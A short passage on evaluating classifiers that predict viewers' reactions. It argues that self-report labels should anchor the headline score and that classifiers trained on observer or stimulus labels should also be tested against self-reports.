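The self-report score should be the headline result because it matches the target, even though it is the lowest of the three. Each score comes from a classifier trained and tested on the same kind of label. Researchers who want to train on observer or stimulus labels, perhaps because they have more of them, should also report how well each of those two classifiers predicts the viewers' self-reports. If the classifier trained on observer labels scored above 0.587 on that test, developers would have a good reason to train on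 observer labels while still testing against self-report.
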